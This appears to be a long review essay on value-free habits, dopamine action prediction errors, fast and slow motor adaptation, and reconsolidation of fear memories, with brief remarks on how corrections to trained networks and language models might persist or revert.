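Suppose an agent has long pressed a lever for reward, so that the value and the habit strength of pressing are both 1. Value learns at a rate of 0.2 and habit at 0.02. The reward now stops, and something prevents the agent from pressing. It needs another source of evidence about the missing reward, so let it watch another agent press the lever for nothing. On each trial the value loses 20 percent of what is left and the habit loses 2 percent. After 20 trials,

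value = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01 and habit = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The habit would need about 220 trials to fall as far as the value fell in 20. Zhang and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of the habit rates that Miller and colleagues used. At that rate, the habit would still be at 0.98 after 20 trials.

If the agent keeps pressing, the habit does not weaken, because x and H are both 1 on every trial and the action prediction error is therefore zero. The table compares this with a habit made of stored value that learns at the same slow rate and receives the same evidence that the reward has stopped.

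| Trials since reward stopped | Value, rate 0.2 | Stored-value habit, rate 0.02 | Value-free habit, action withheld | Value-free habit, action continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The two accounts make the same prediction only if the action stops and the agent sees that the reward is missing. If the agent neither presses nor watches anyone press, it gets no evidence about reward, so a stored value stays at 1 while a value-free habit still fades. An old stored value weakens only when the action happens and goes unrewarded, whereas a value-free habit weakens only when the action stops.

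An agent that is free to choose will not press on every trial, so we also need to work out how often it presses. If w stays at 0.5, both β constants are 5, and waiting is worth nothing, the agent presses 99 percent of the time before the reward stops. Once the value of pressing has fallen to 0.01, with the habit still at 1, it presses 93 percent of the time. In the agent that could not press for 20 trials, the habit of pressing has fallen to 0.67 and the habit of waiting has risen to 0.33. When that agent can choose again, it presses on about 70 percent of trials. This is more than 0.67, so on average the habit grows back towards about 0.86, the level at which habit strength and rate of pressing match, and the 20 trials of prevention have almost no lasting effect.

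The outcome depends on the constants. If w times β_h were below 2 instead of 2.5, pressing would drift down to half of all trials, as it would for an agent with no preference. Giving the alternative some value is a more reliable remedy. If waiting has a value of 1, pressing drops to about 50 percent at once, waiting gains habit strength, and pressing eventually settles below 1 percent. A new value estimate can change a value-free habit only by changing what the agent does, and a low value for the old action may not change behavior much when no other action has a higher value.

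An actor-critic program uses the reward prediction error to update its policy, so the policy is not value-free in this sense. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to value-free because it uses no reward. Fine-tuning a language model on an unfiltered sample of its own answers would tend to preserve whatever it already does, good or bad.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

Learning a value-free habit requires a teaching signal that tracks actions and ignores reward. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is better known for tracking reward, and many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error much like the δ that trains a critic. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for a dopamine signal that tracks actions in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones,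 and earned a reward for going to the port on one side if the tones were mostly low or the other side if they were mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions.

Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine hardly responded to outcomes but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This movement signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for the decline. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again, although the movement was the same. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal. This pattern fits an action prediction error, which should be large when the situation does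 not yet predict the action and should not depend on the reward.

These recordings show only correlations, so the researchers tested causation by using light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choice on trials where the sound favoured one side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that choice. The light did not bias the choice on the trial itself, and it had no effect when it came with the outcome. Nor did it act as a reward, since mice showed no preference for a place where they received it. The pattern reversed in a free-choice task, where triggering dopamine in the ventral striatum made mice favour a port but triggering it in the tail did not.

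An animal cannot learn which choices are rewarded through repetition alone. Greenstreet and colleagues built a model that combined an actor and critic with a value-free controller. By itself, the value-free controller kept choosing left and right at random. The combined model learned faster than the actor and critic alone, because the value-free controller reinforced the actor's choices once they became consistent. Mice matched this pattern. Those that had lost the tail of the striatum, or its dopamine supply, before training learned more slowly and reached a lower peak performance. Briefly silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but its effect on choices grew once the mice were right more than about 65 percent of the time.

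The model also suggests how control of behaviour could pass from the actor to the value-free controller. When the researchers let the actor's connections decay while reward prediction errors were small, the value-free controller gradually took over. The critic still held the values, but the actor that had linked them to behaviour had faded. In a system built like this, correcting the critic after training would not change the behaviour until something made the agent act differently. Greenstreet and colleagues also cite evidence that associations in the corresponding region of the primate brain last more than 100 days without reward.

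The study is strong evidence for a value-free teaching signal. It is weaker evidence that this signal explains why overtrained rats keep working for food they no longer want, because the link to outcome devaluation comes from the models. The same region also responded to threats in the same mice, and how it handles both is unknown. Collingwood fitted several models to the mouse recordings and found that action prediction errors described the dopamine in the tail better than reward prediction errors did. Her supervisor, Rafal Bogacz, had proposed one of the original action-prediction models, and her analysis used the same data, so it supports the interpretation but is not an independent experiment.

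### Habits that cover a goal without erasing it

Extended practice does not always produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed for food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food was devalued. Rats that can press at any time during a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The difference depended on whether the food was predictable. When every tone brought a chance to earn food, the rats formed a habit, but when only half the tones did, they remained goal-directed, even with the number of rewards held equal. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is certain. However, when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed habits under both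 arrangements. Neither of the two accounts clearly predicts that certainty plays a role.

Bouton and Steinfeld then asked whether a habit replaces the goal-directed knowledge that came before it. They gave rats a little lever training in box A, enough for goal-directed pressing, and then much more in box B. They devalued the food in both boxes and tested the rats without reward. Devaluation reduced pressing in box A but not in box B. In another experiment, pressing that had become a habit in box B was goal-directed again in a third box, where the rats had never pressed before.

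No food came during these tests, so the rats could not have relearned there that pressing produces it. That knowledge must have survived the formation of the habit, which contradicts a recent model by Perez and Dickinson that assumes a habit erases it. Bouton compares this to his account of extinction and suggests that the habit suppresses the earlier knowledge only in the context where the habit formed. The survival of the knowledge is well supported, but it is less certain that the habit actively inhibits it. The results would be the same if the habit simply influenced behavior more strongly than the knowledge did in the box where the habit formed.

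Surprise can also stop a habit from controlling behavior. Overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again after one session in which the lever delivered sucrose pellets instead of the usual grain, or the reverse. A meal of unfamiliar pellets in the home cage just before the test had the same effect, as did sessions of free food in a different box, if they alternated with the last sessions of lever training. None of these treatments taught the rats anything new about the relation between the lever and the devalued food.

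The habits were as durable as the knowledge underlying them. In another experiment, Steinfeld and Bouton trained a habit in box A, devalued the food, and then let the rats press without reward in box B until they had almost stopped. The rats pressed again when returned to box A, which is ordinary renewal. But they pressed as much for the devalued food as for food that was still good. In a third box, the pressing also returned, but as goal-directed behaviour. As in the popcorn study, a test in the wrong place would not have detected the habit.

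### A replaced habit that reappeared

Smith, Graybiel and colleagues found that a replaced habit was still stored in rats' brains. *Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry* describes how they trained the rats in a T-shaped maze, using a cue to signal where the reward was. After long training, the rats kept running to a reward even when it had lost its value. The researchers had made neurons in the infralimbic cortex, an area near the front of the brain, sensitive to light so that they could silence them briefly and repeatedly. Silencing them disrupted the habit, and a new one replaced it. When the researchers silenced the same neurons again while the rats were performing the new habit, the original one came back.

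The rats switched immediately, so they had no time to relearn the old routine. The original habit had been latent, but it took an intervention in the brain to make it return, so the result doesn't show how often a replaced habit would return by itself.

In a related experiment described in *Investigating habits*, researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex on every day of overtraining. When they later devalued one reward and tested the rats with the cortex working normally, the rats avoided that reward, as if they had never had the extra training. The area therefore seems to matter for forming habits as well as for expressing them. Its exact role is in dispute, partly because the silencing did not target particular cell types precisely. Bouton also reports that inactivating the area reduced an extensively trained response in rats that were still sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that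 it supports well-practised behaviour in general, not only habits.

Removing part of a computer program can expose a habit in a similar way. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with two neural networks that each produced a policy. Training penalised one policy for complexity and the other for straying from the simpler one. The agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, with one goal indicated more often. The intact agent reached both goals. When the researchers removed the network that produced the more complex policy, the agent always went to the more frequent goal, whatever the cue.

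The complexity penalty had made the simple policy drop the cue. The policy had not lagged behind, since both networks had received the same inputs and trained at the same time. A habit-like policy can therefore persist beneath correct behaviour because it leaves out information such as the cue, even if it learns as quickly as everything else. The demonstration is clear but small, and its designers built in the two-part structure. An ordinary language model has no separate simple policy to uncover, though it might develop something similar within a single network.

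### The search for habits in people

The finding that long practice makes people insensitive to outcome devaluation has been hard to reproduce. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported several experiments in which overtraining failed to produce a habit. Oh and Collins list further failures from 2022 and 2023 in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*.

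*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes another failed attempt to detect habit formation in people, this time by weakening the link between a response and its reward instead of devaluing the reward. It also casts doubt on some earlier successes with that method, because a person who keeps responding may be making the best choice if responding has no downside and still raises the chance of a reward even slightly.

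One reply to de Wit and colleagues, suggested by Bouton, is that people did form habits but lost them before the test. He bases this on his experiments with rats, in which an unexpected pellet could restore goal-directed control. An unidentified feature of the human experiments might have done the same. This is plausible but hard to refute until someone identifies the feature.

A second reply is that people have the habit but override it. Luque and colleagues found that after several days of training, people became slower to give the correct response to a devalued stimulus, as though they first had to suppress the old response. Hardwick and colleagues trained people to press particular keys for particular stimuli, then changed which keys were correct and controlled how long people had to respond. People with several days of practice made more of the old responses than those with little practice,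 mainly when they had to answer within 0.6 seconds. With more time, they mostly pressed the correct keys.

Collingwood reanalysed Hardwick and colleagues' data and found that a model with value-free habits best described most participants. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also reports a tendency to repeat past actions that does not depend directly on their rewards and that weakens goal-directed control as repetition builds up. Both results favour Miller and colleagues' account, but they depend on comparisons between models, and an untested model could fit better.

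Oh and Collins tried to produce habits within an hour without forcing anyone to hurry. Participants learned which keys to press at places in a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. In a second context, marked by a different colour, two of the correct keys swapped places. The test then mixed the two contexts and gave people three seconds to make as many correct presses as they could. The researchers measured how much more often people mistakenly used the first context's responses than the second's, after allowing for random errors. Between half a second and one second into the response period, this index was 0.17 higher in the 600-trial group than in the 200-trial group. In the last half second, the difference was only about 0.02, which was not significant.

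The effect of practice is less direct than the index suggests. Most of it came from the longer-trained group making fewer mistakes in the familiar context, and their increase in old responses in the new context was not significant on its own. The researchers also excluded 70 of 143 participants, mostly for inattention or for pressing keys indiscriminately. Their model reproduced the main pattern without a value-free habit, by mixing two sets of learned values in proportions that shifted during the three seconds, so this experiment does not favour repetition over stored values as the explanation. It does suggest that people who know the new response can still briefly give the old one, and will give the new one if they have another two seconds.

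## Arm movements that drift back to an earlier adaptation

An old response can return within minutes if two memories have been cancelling each other out and one of them fades sooner. The clearest evidence comes from motor adaptation, in which people adjust their movements for a steady disturbance. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, asked 14 people to hold the handle of a robotic arm and reach for targets 10 centimetres away. On some reaches the robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, and people learned to push back.

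The robot could also confine the hand to a narrow channel, keeping it within 0.6 millimetres of a straight line. People then made almost no error, but the researchers could still measure how hard they pushed against the side of the channel, which showed the force they were prepared for.

The participants made about 130 reaches against one force, then 15 against the opposite force and 95 in the channel. On the first few channel reaches they barely pushed, or pushed slightly in the direction that suited the second force. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches they began to push as they had learned to against the first force, and this push then slowly faded. Half the participants had started with a clockwise force and half with a counterclockwise one. Both groups drifted back towards the adaptation they had learned first, so a natural tendency to push to one side can't explain the result.

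### Two processes that cancel out

Smith and colleagues explain the rebound with two processes that learn from the same error. Let f be the force on a reach, with 1 for the first force, −1 for its opposite and 0 for none. The outputs of the fast and slow processes, x_f and x_s, add up to the force the person compensates for, so the error is

e = f − (x_f + x_s)

After each reach, each process retains a fraction of its state and adds a fraction of the error. With the values that best fit the participants' data, the rules are

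x_f ← 0.59 x_f + 0.21 e

x_s ← 0.992 x_s + 0.02 e

The fast process learns about ten times as much from each error as the slow one, but it loses 41 percent of its state on every reach, while the slow one loses 0.8 percent. The table applies these rules to the experiment, leaving out the occasional channel reaches during the first phase.

| Point in the experiment | Fast process | Slow process | Net output |
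|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 reaches against the first force | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| After 130 reaches against the first force | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| After 3 reaches against the opposite force | −0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 15 reaches against the opposite force | −0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| After 3 channel reaches | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| After 9 channel reaches | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| After 95 channel reaches | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

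The fast process produces most of the early improvement, but by the end of the first phase the slow one accounts for about four-fifths of the compensation. When the force reverses, the first error is −1 − 0.73 = −1.73. This error moves the fast process from 0.14 to −0.28 but the slow one only from 0.58 to 0.55. After three reaches the two almost cancel, and behaviour looks as it did before training.

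By the fifteenth reach the net output is slightly negative, although the slow process still retains part of the first adaptation. In the channel the error is zero, so both processes only decay. After nine reaches the fast process has almost fully decayed, and the slow one pushes the arm in the old direction. The model predicts a rebound about twice as large, to 0.45, if the opposite training stops after three reaches, when behaviour first looks normal.

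The rebound requires the fast process to forget faster than the slow one, as well as learn faster. If both processes lost the same fraction of their state on each reach, a fast process at −0.48 and a slow one at 0.48 would shrink together, and their sum would stay at zero.

The same imbalance explains savings after a short period of opposite training. If the first force returns when the two processes cancel, the net output rises to 0.43 after one reach, compared with ten reaches the first time. The model also explains why people learn an opposite force more slowly after long practice with the first one. Körding, Tenenbaum and Shadmehr (2006) suggest that a nervous system might work this way because muscles recover quickly from fatigue but change slowly with disease, so a learner should estimate disturbances on several timescales.

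The experiment is good evidence for the rebound, because the model predicted its direction, its quick rise and its slow fall. The standard form of an earlier model, with one process for increasing a movement and another for decreasing it, predicted no rebound. The experiment is weaker evidence about the mechanism behind the rebound because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the results would look identical if errors trained only the fast process and the fast process then trained the slow one. Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) propose a model of this kind in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, in which one component estimates a persistent disturbance and gradually trains a slower component. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* reports impairment in only the fast process, which is some evidence that the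 two processes can fail separately.

### Savings that two rates cannot explain

The model explains savings less well after a long washout, a period of reaches without any disturbance. With the values above, 800 such reaches would bring both processes nearly to zero, so relearning should be no faster than the original learning. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* makes the general point that a linear model with fixed rates cannot protect an old adaptation from a sustained washout.

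Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, tested this with a cursor that moved at a 30-degree angle to the hand. Forty people practised for 80 reaches, then again after washouts of 40 and 800 reaches. The longer washout removed any measurable adaptation, but people still relearned faster. By the tenth reach they had corrected for about 81 percent of the rotation, compared with 63 percent the first time.

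The researchers also inserted 60-second pauses to separate memory that faded during the pause from memory that lasted. Early in the washout, after 16 to 25 reaches, overall adaptation had fallen below 10 percent of its earlier level, but about 40 percent of the lasting part remained. The old adaptation was therefore stronger after only a minute's rest than before it. Smith and colleagues had written their model in terms of reaches because earlier studies found that time alone had little effect for up to an hour, but at least one component of motor memory does fade with time.

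The volatile part of the memory was two to three times as large on the tenth reach of relearning as on the tenth reach of initial learning, while the lasting part came back more slowly than it had first developed. This contradicts the two-process model, which predicts that the lasting part speeds up relearning. In a separate experiment, the lasting part predicted what people retained a day later. Hadjiosif and colleagues suggest that people had become more responsive to a familiar error, so faster relearning need not mean that an old response had survived intact.

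Incomplete washout might also explain some savings. *The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* proposes that adaptation can survive in directions of movement that washout reaches do not cover. A person who has adapted to a rotated cursor moves the hand at an angle to the target, but during washout the hand returns to a straight path, so some of the original adaptation might remain for the angled movements.

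Two timescales are also too few for longer learning. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* found that the effects of earlier practice lasted longer than the model predicted, which may point to still slower processes. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* argues similarly about skills that people practise for months or years, since most experiments supporting the two-process model lasted no more than several hundred movements.

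### Inferring which force is present

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, argue that people store a separate memory for each context and continually estimate which context they are in, much as in hidden-cause accounts of extinction. In their model, the output is an average of the memories, weighted by probability:

output = the sum, over contexts, of (probability of the context × adaptation stored for it)

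Suppose the memory for the first force is 0.8, the memory for the opposite force is −0.8, and each context has a probability of 0.5. The output is then zero. If the probability of the first context rises to 0.7, the output becomes 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32, although neither memory has changed. Heald and colleagues call this apparent learning and distinguish it from proper learning, which changes the memories themselves.

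In the channel, people can't feel which force would otherwise be present, so their estimate shifts towards the force they have experienced most often, and the first adaptation returns. The account also explains savings (faster relearning) after a full washout, because the old memory remains protected and people expect the first force more readily when they experience it again.

Both accounts predict spontaneous recovery, so Heald and colleagues designed a test in which a reminder clearly signals a change of context. Two groups of eight people made 125 reaches against one force, 15 against its opposite and 150 in the channel. For one group, the researchers replaced the third and fourth channel reaches with reaches against the first force. In the two-process model, the fast process should respond strongly to these reminders and then lose most of what it has learned within a few reaches. With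 Smith and colleagues' values, the net output rises to 0.46 and drops to 0.27 five reaches later. If the reminders convince people that the first context is back, the old adaptation should return strongly and last.

The old adaptation returned strongly. After an initial decline it levelled off instead of decaying steadily towards zero, and some of it lasted until the end of the experiment. The contextual model fitted better than the model with fixed fast and slow decay for six of the eight people in each group, even after a penalty for its two additional parameters. Adding a third process to the fast-and-slow model did not remove the mismatch. The groups were small, but the difference in time course is hard to reconcile with fixed fast and slow decay.

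Heald and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which tripling the first phase from 200 to 600 reaches increased later recovery. With Smith and colleagues' values, the slow process is already within 2 percent of its limit after 200 reaches, so the other 400 should add almost nothing. In the contextual model, the extra reaches raise the estimated probability of the first force later on. This comparison is less direct because the experiment used a rotated cursor, for which the two-process values might differ.

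Another experiment tested whether context also controls which memory changes. Twenty-four people learned to associate each of two targets with a different force. The researchers then measured how much one reach changed the memory for the first target's context. The change was largest when both the target and the force matched that context, smallest when neither did, and intermediate when only one did. Before training, the changes did not differ reliably. The original two-process model can't reproduce this pattern because it doesn't represent the target as a cue.

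Brain imaging offers some support for the idea that people retrieve a stored memory. Rezaei, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The retrieval of previously learned motor memories*, found that savings on a second day correlated with the return of activity patterns from initial learning. The patterns returned in the default mode network, a group of brain regions outside the areas that directly handle sensation and movement. The correlation doesn't establish that the returning activity caused the savings.

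The contextual account better explains the reminder and cue experiments, but it does not remove the need for different learning speeds. Hadjiosif and colleagues argue that the volatile and lasting memories they describe are direct evidence of such speeds. People may well infer the context and also have several memories within it that form and fade at different rates.

### Fast and slow processes in a trained network

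A trained network would rebound in the same way as an arm movement only if two memories contributed to its output and later training mainly changed the one that fades sooner. A critic and a policy do not meet this condition, even if the critic learns faster, because only the policy chooses actions.

Some recent designs come closer. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a network that predicts how an environment will behave and corrects itself with a fast state that decays and a slow state with no decay factor. If a brief opposite disturbance moved mainly the fast state, an earlier correction held in the slow state could reappear as the fast state decayed. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) gives a language model a memory that keeps learning while its other weights stay frozen. When the researchers adapted it to six kinds of text in turn, later text often erased what the memory had gained from earlier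 text. A behavioural correction stored only in that memory could be lost the same way, leaving the frozen weights to determine behaviour, but the experiment measured only how well the model predicted text.

A prompt can also serve as a fast process. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats prompt text as fast weights and a language model's parameters as slow weights, and trains both. The parameters move less from their starting point because the text supplies part of what the task requires. The text does not fade by itself, but if someone deletes it, any new behaviour that depended on it may vanish at once.

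Ordinary weights change only during training steps. In the equations above, this means that both processes retain all of their state, so the net output stays the same when there is no error to learn from. Some developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly, but it also acts only during training steps. A stored model therefore should not drift back to an old behaviour after a month, although further training can still move it there.

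An old adaptation may persist even when there is no rebound. Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026), in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, trained 40 neural networks to move a simulated arm, first against a sideways force, then without it for about three times as long, and then against it again. Nothing in the input signalled whether the force was present. After the training without the force, hand paths were within 0.1 millimetres of their original accuracy, but the networks made smaller initial errors when the force returned and relearned faster. Networks that had first learned the opposite force did not have this advantage.

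Part of the networks' internal activity before each movement stayed shifted after the first training. When the researchers pushed this activity further in the same direction, the networks' initial error was smaller once the force returned. Pushing it the other way made the error larger and could eliminate the savings. Savings were also more common in larger networks, which may have had more capacity to retain the old adaptation without disturbing ordinary movement.

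## Attempts to rewrite a memory by recalling it

Extinction and opposite training in the earlier experiments often left much of the original learning in place. Some researchers have tried to change that learning directly by prompting an animal or a person to recall it just before retraining. They rely on reconsolidation, a proposed process in which a recalled memory can be changed until the brain stores it again. If the method works, a short reminder could determine whether retraining replaces an old response or only suppresses it.

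### Recall before a shock or a drug

In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis challenged psychologists' assumption that a memory is fragile only while it is new. As Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) recount in *The computational nature of memory modification*, electroconvulsive shock to the brain had no effect on a fear that animals had learned a day earlier, but the animals later lost their fear when the experimenters briefly presented the frightening cue before the shock.

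In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux found a similar effect with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. They taught rats to fear a cue, presented it again later, and injected the drug into the lateral amygdala, a small brain region involved in learned fear. Rats injected soon after the reminder froze less in a later test, but a delayed injection didn't have this effect. The usual explanation is that a recalled memory needs new proteins to become stable again. Later researchers estimated that the memory can be changed for about six hours after recall.

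A loss of fear doesn't prove the memory is gone. In one experiment that Gershman and colleagues describe, rats given such a drug after a reminder showed less fear the next day, but their fear had recovered by the sixth day. In another, researchers gave the drug after the original training and again just before the test, and the second dose restored the fear. The drugged state may have become part of the context the animals needed to recall the memory.

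Failed experiments may also be missing from the record. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020) reported evidence of publication bias in this area in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* describes an experiment in which propranolol, a common blood-pressure drug, did not weaken people's fear when they took it after a reminder.

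### One reminder, a wait, then extinction

Drugs that block protein production are not safe for people, so a method without them would be more useful. *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries* (Schaeffer, 2021) summarises an experiment published by Monfils and colleagues in 2009. Rats received three pairings of a tone and a shock, and later heard the tone 19 times without the shock. The groups differed only in the gap between the first of these tones and the other 18: no extra gap, 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours.

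Fear did not return after a delay (spontaneous recovery) in rats with a gap of 10 minutes or 1 hour between the reminder and extinction, but it did in the other groups. A one-hour gap also prevented fear from returning in another place (renewal) or after a new shock (reinstatement). A competing safety memory should lose some of its influence in these situations, so Monfils and colleagues concluded that extinction had altered the original memory. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* describes the proposed change as updating a memory that the tone means danger to a memory that it doesn't. Gershman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which extinction after a reminder removed certain receptors from connections between brain cells, apparently reversing a change made by fear conditioning.

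When Monfils and colleagues paired the tone with shocks again, rats from the one-hour group learned less fear than rats that had never had the original pairings. If the method had only erased the old association, the two groups should have learned equally well. The treated rats seem to have kept something, perhaps the knowledge that the tone was usually harmless.

*Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of the method on 65 people. One coloured square came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38 percent of its trials, and another never did. The next day, 20 people saw the shock-paired square once, as a reminder, and began extinction 10 minutes later. Another 23 had the same reminder but began extinction six hours later, and 22 had extinction without a reminder. The researchers measured fear by changes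 in how well the skin conducted electricity.

A day after extinction, fear had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the 10-minute group. About a year later, 19 participants came back and received four shocks without the squares. Fear returned in the 11 people from the other two groups, but not in the eight from the 10-minute group. In a second experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares and saw only one as a reminder. After extinction and four more shocks, their fear returned only for the square they had not been reminded of.

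### The replication record

In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the first human experiment with the 10-minute and no-reminder groups. In *The three R's of scientific integrity*, McIntosh and Chambers (2020) describe the problems this exposed in the original. About three-quarters of the first 35 participants did not meet the published criteria for learning the fear and then losing it, although Schiller and colleagues had reported excluding only 8 percent.

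Schiller replied that the six reported exclusions covered only people who had completed all three days. The team had also excluded around half of everyone enrolled through "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available". The original researchers shared most of their data and published an addendum in 2018. They also proposed 11 conditional rules to approximate their exclusion decisions, and the rules matched those decisions in 93 percent of cases.

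Using these rules, Chalkia and colleagues recruited 246 people and analysed 124, nearly three times as many as in the two original groups. The reminder gave no benefit. In a companion reanalysis of the 2010 data, the claimed pattern appeared only with the original judgement calls about whom to exclude. It disappeared when the analysts used the criteria in the 2010 paper, those in the addendum, or no exclusions. Even with the original exclusions, the groups did not differ significantly in reinstatement. The analysts also could not reproduce the main statistical result of the second experiment.

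Excluding people who never learned the fear is reasonable, because they have no fear that could return. But deciding case by case whom to exclude can unintentionally favour one group, and this study's result depended on those decisions. McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the study should no longer count as evidence for the method.

Other studies have had mixed results. Chalkia and colleagues list several successes, including *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012), which used unpleasant sounds. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two experiments in which a reminder did not prevent the return of fear. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found that only a minority of later human studies had replicated the benefit. *Extinction after fear memory reactivation fails to eliminate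 renewal in rats* describes an attempt in rats with four kinds of reminder, including the tone alone and the shock alone.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found that the method had a small-to-moderate benefit for fear in humans and no significant benefit for fear in animals. It found a large benefit for animals' memories of rewards, which is the best remaining reason to take the method seriously. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, but a statistical check for such bias showed no need for correction.

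Supporters argue that many failed attempts changed important details, for example by adding loud noises or asking people to rate how much they expected a shock. Such changes don't explain why a close replication failed. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* offers another defence, that the procedure works only if the reminder first makes the memory unstable. That would be hard to refute unless researchers could detect the instability independently of whether fear returned.

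### Suppression within half an hour

A reminder might also reduce fear without changing the stored memory. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 57 people 30 minutes after extinction, when reconsolidation should not yet have finished. After four shocks, fear returned in people who had received no reminder but not in those who had.

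In a second experiment, 79 people learned to fear two squares and then saw one of them as a reminder. Fear returned to neither square in the group tested after 30 minutes, to both in the six-hour group, and only to the square not used as a reminder in the 24-hour group. In a third experiment, with 75 people, magnetic stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling thoughts, removed the short-term benefit. Ni and colleagues suggest that the procedure first suppresses fear briefly and later changes the specific memory the person recalled.

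The journal's reviewers doubted that the results showed two mechanisms. In the second experiment, Ni and colleagues dropped 19 people from the 30-minute group after the first day, but only five from the six-hour group. The 30-minute group seemed to respond unusually strongly to the safe square during the test. The researchers subtracted this response from the response to each danger square, so it could have made fear appear absent. The six-hour group also took its test at a different time of day.

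The 24-hour result agrees with the 2010 experiments, but the team included Schiller and did not preregister the studies. Short-lived suppression is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

### Old cause or new cause

The reminder is itself an extinction trial, so a theory needs to explain why a pause after the first trial should matter. Gershman and colleagues extend the hidden-cause account of extinction, in which a learner asks whether an event came from a familiar cause or a new one. Their model goes through four steps on each trial:

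1. Each past trial assigned to a cause adds 1 ÷ (time since that trial) to that cause's prior. A new cause has a prior of 0.1.
2. As in the earlier hidden-cause model, the learner combines each prior with how well that cause predicts what happened. This gives the probability q of each cause.
3. The learner updates each cause's predicted shock, w, in proportion to q.
4. If there is time before the next trial, the learner repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new predictions, up to three rounds in total.

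When the tone is present, the update is

w ← w + 0.3 q (r − w)

where r is the strength of the shock that occurred, or 0 if there was none. A larger surprise makes the error r − w larger, but it also makes the old cause less probable and so reduces q. The old memory therefore changes most when the surprise is moderate.

Suppose a rat had three pairings of tone and shock a day ago and now hears the tone alone. With the published settings, if the old cause predicts a shock of strength 0.25, the first round lowers that prediction by 0.05. A prediction of 1 falls by 0.12, but a prediction of 2 falls by only 0.01, because in that case the rat is about 98 percent confident that a new cause is active, and it forms a second memory.

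The pause matters because of the repeated rounds, which Gershman and colleagues compare to rumination. An old cause that predicts a shock of strength 1 starts with a probability of 39 percent. The first round lowers its prediction to 0.88, which makes the missing shock less surprising and raises its probability to 46 percent. After the second round, the prediction is 0.76 and the probability is 52 percent. The table shows what happens when the next tone, again without a shock, arrives after different gaps.

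| Gap after the reminder | Rounds of updating | Old cause's predicted shock | Probability that the old cause produced the next tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time step | 1 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 3 time steps | 3 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 100 time steps | 3 | 0.64 | 25% |

With almost no gap after the reminder, the rat attributes the reminder to a new cause, and the next tone comes so soon that it seems to share that cause. A short gap gives the rat time to attribute the reminder to the old cause, so later extinction trials keep weakening the old prediction. After a very long gap, the earlier trials were so long ago that a new cause again seems more likely.

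Gershman and colleagues tested the account only in simulations. Fear returned in the simulated animals with no gap or a long one, but not in those with a short gap. The simulations also reproduced the finding that older and stronger memories are harder to change. This happens in the model because an old memory's cause has a low prior, and a strong memory makes the missing shock more surprising.

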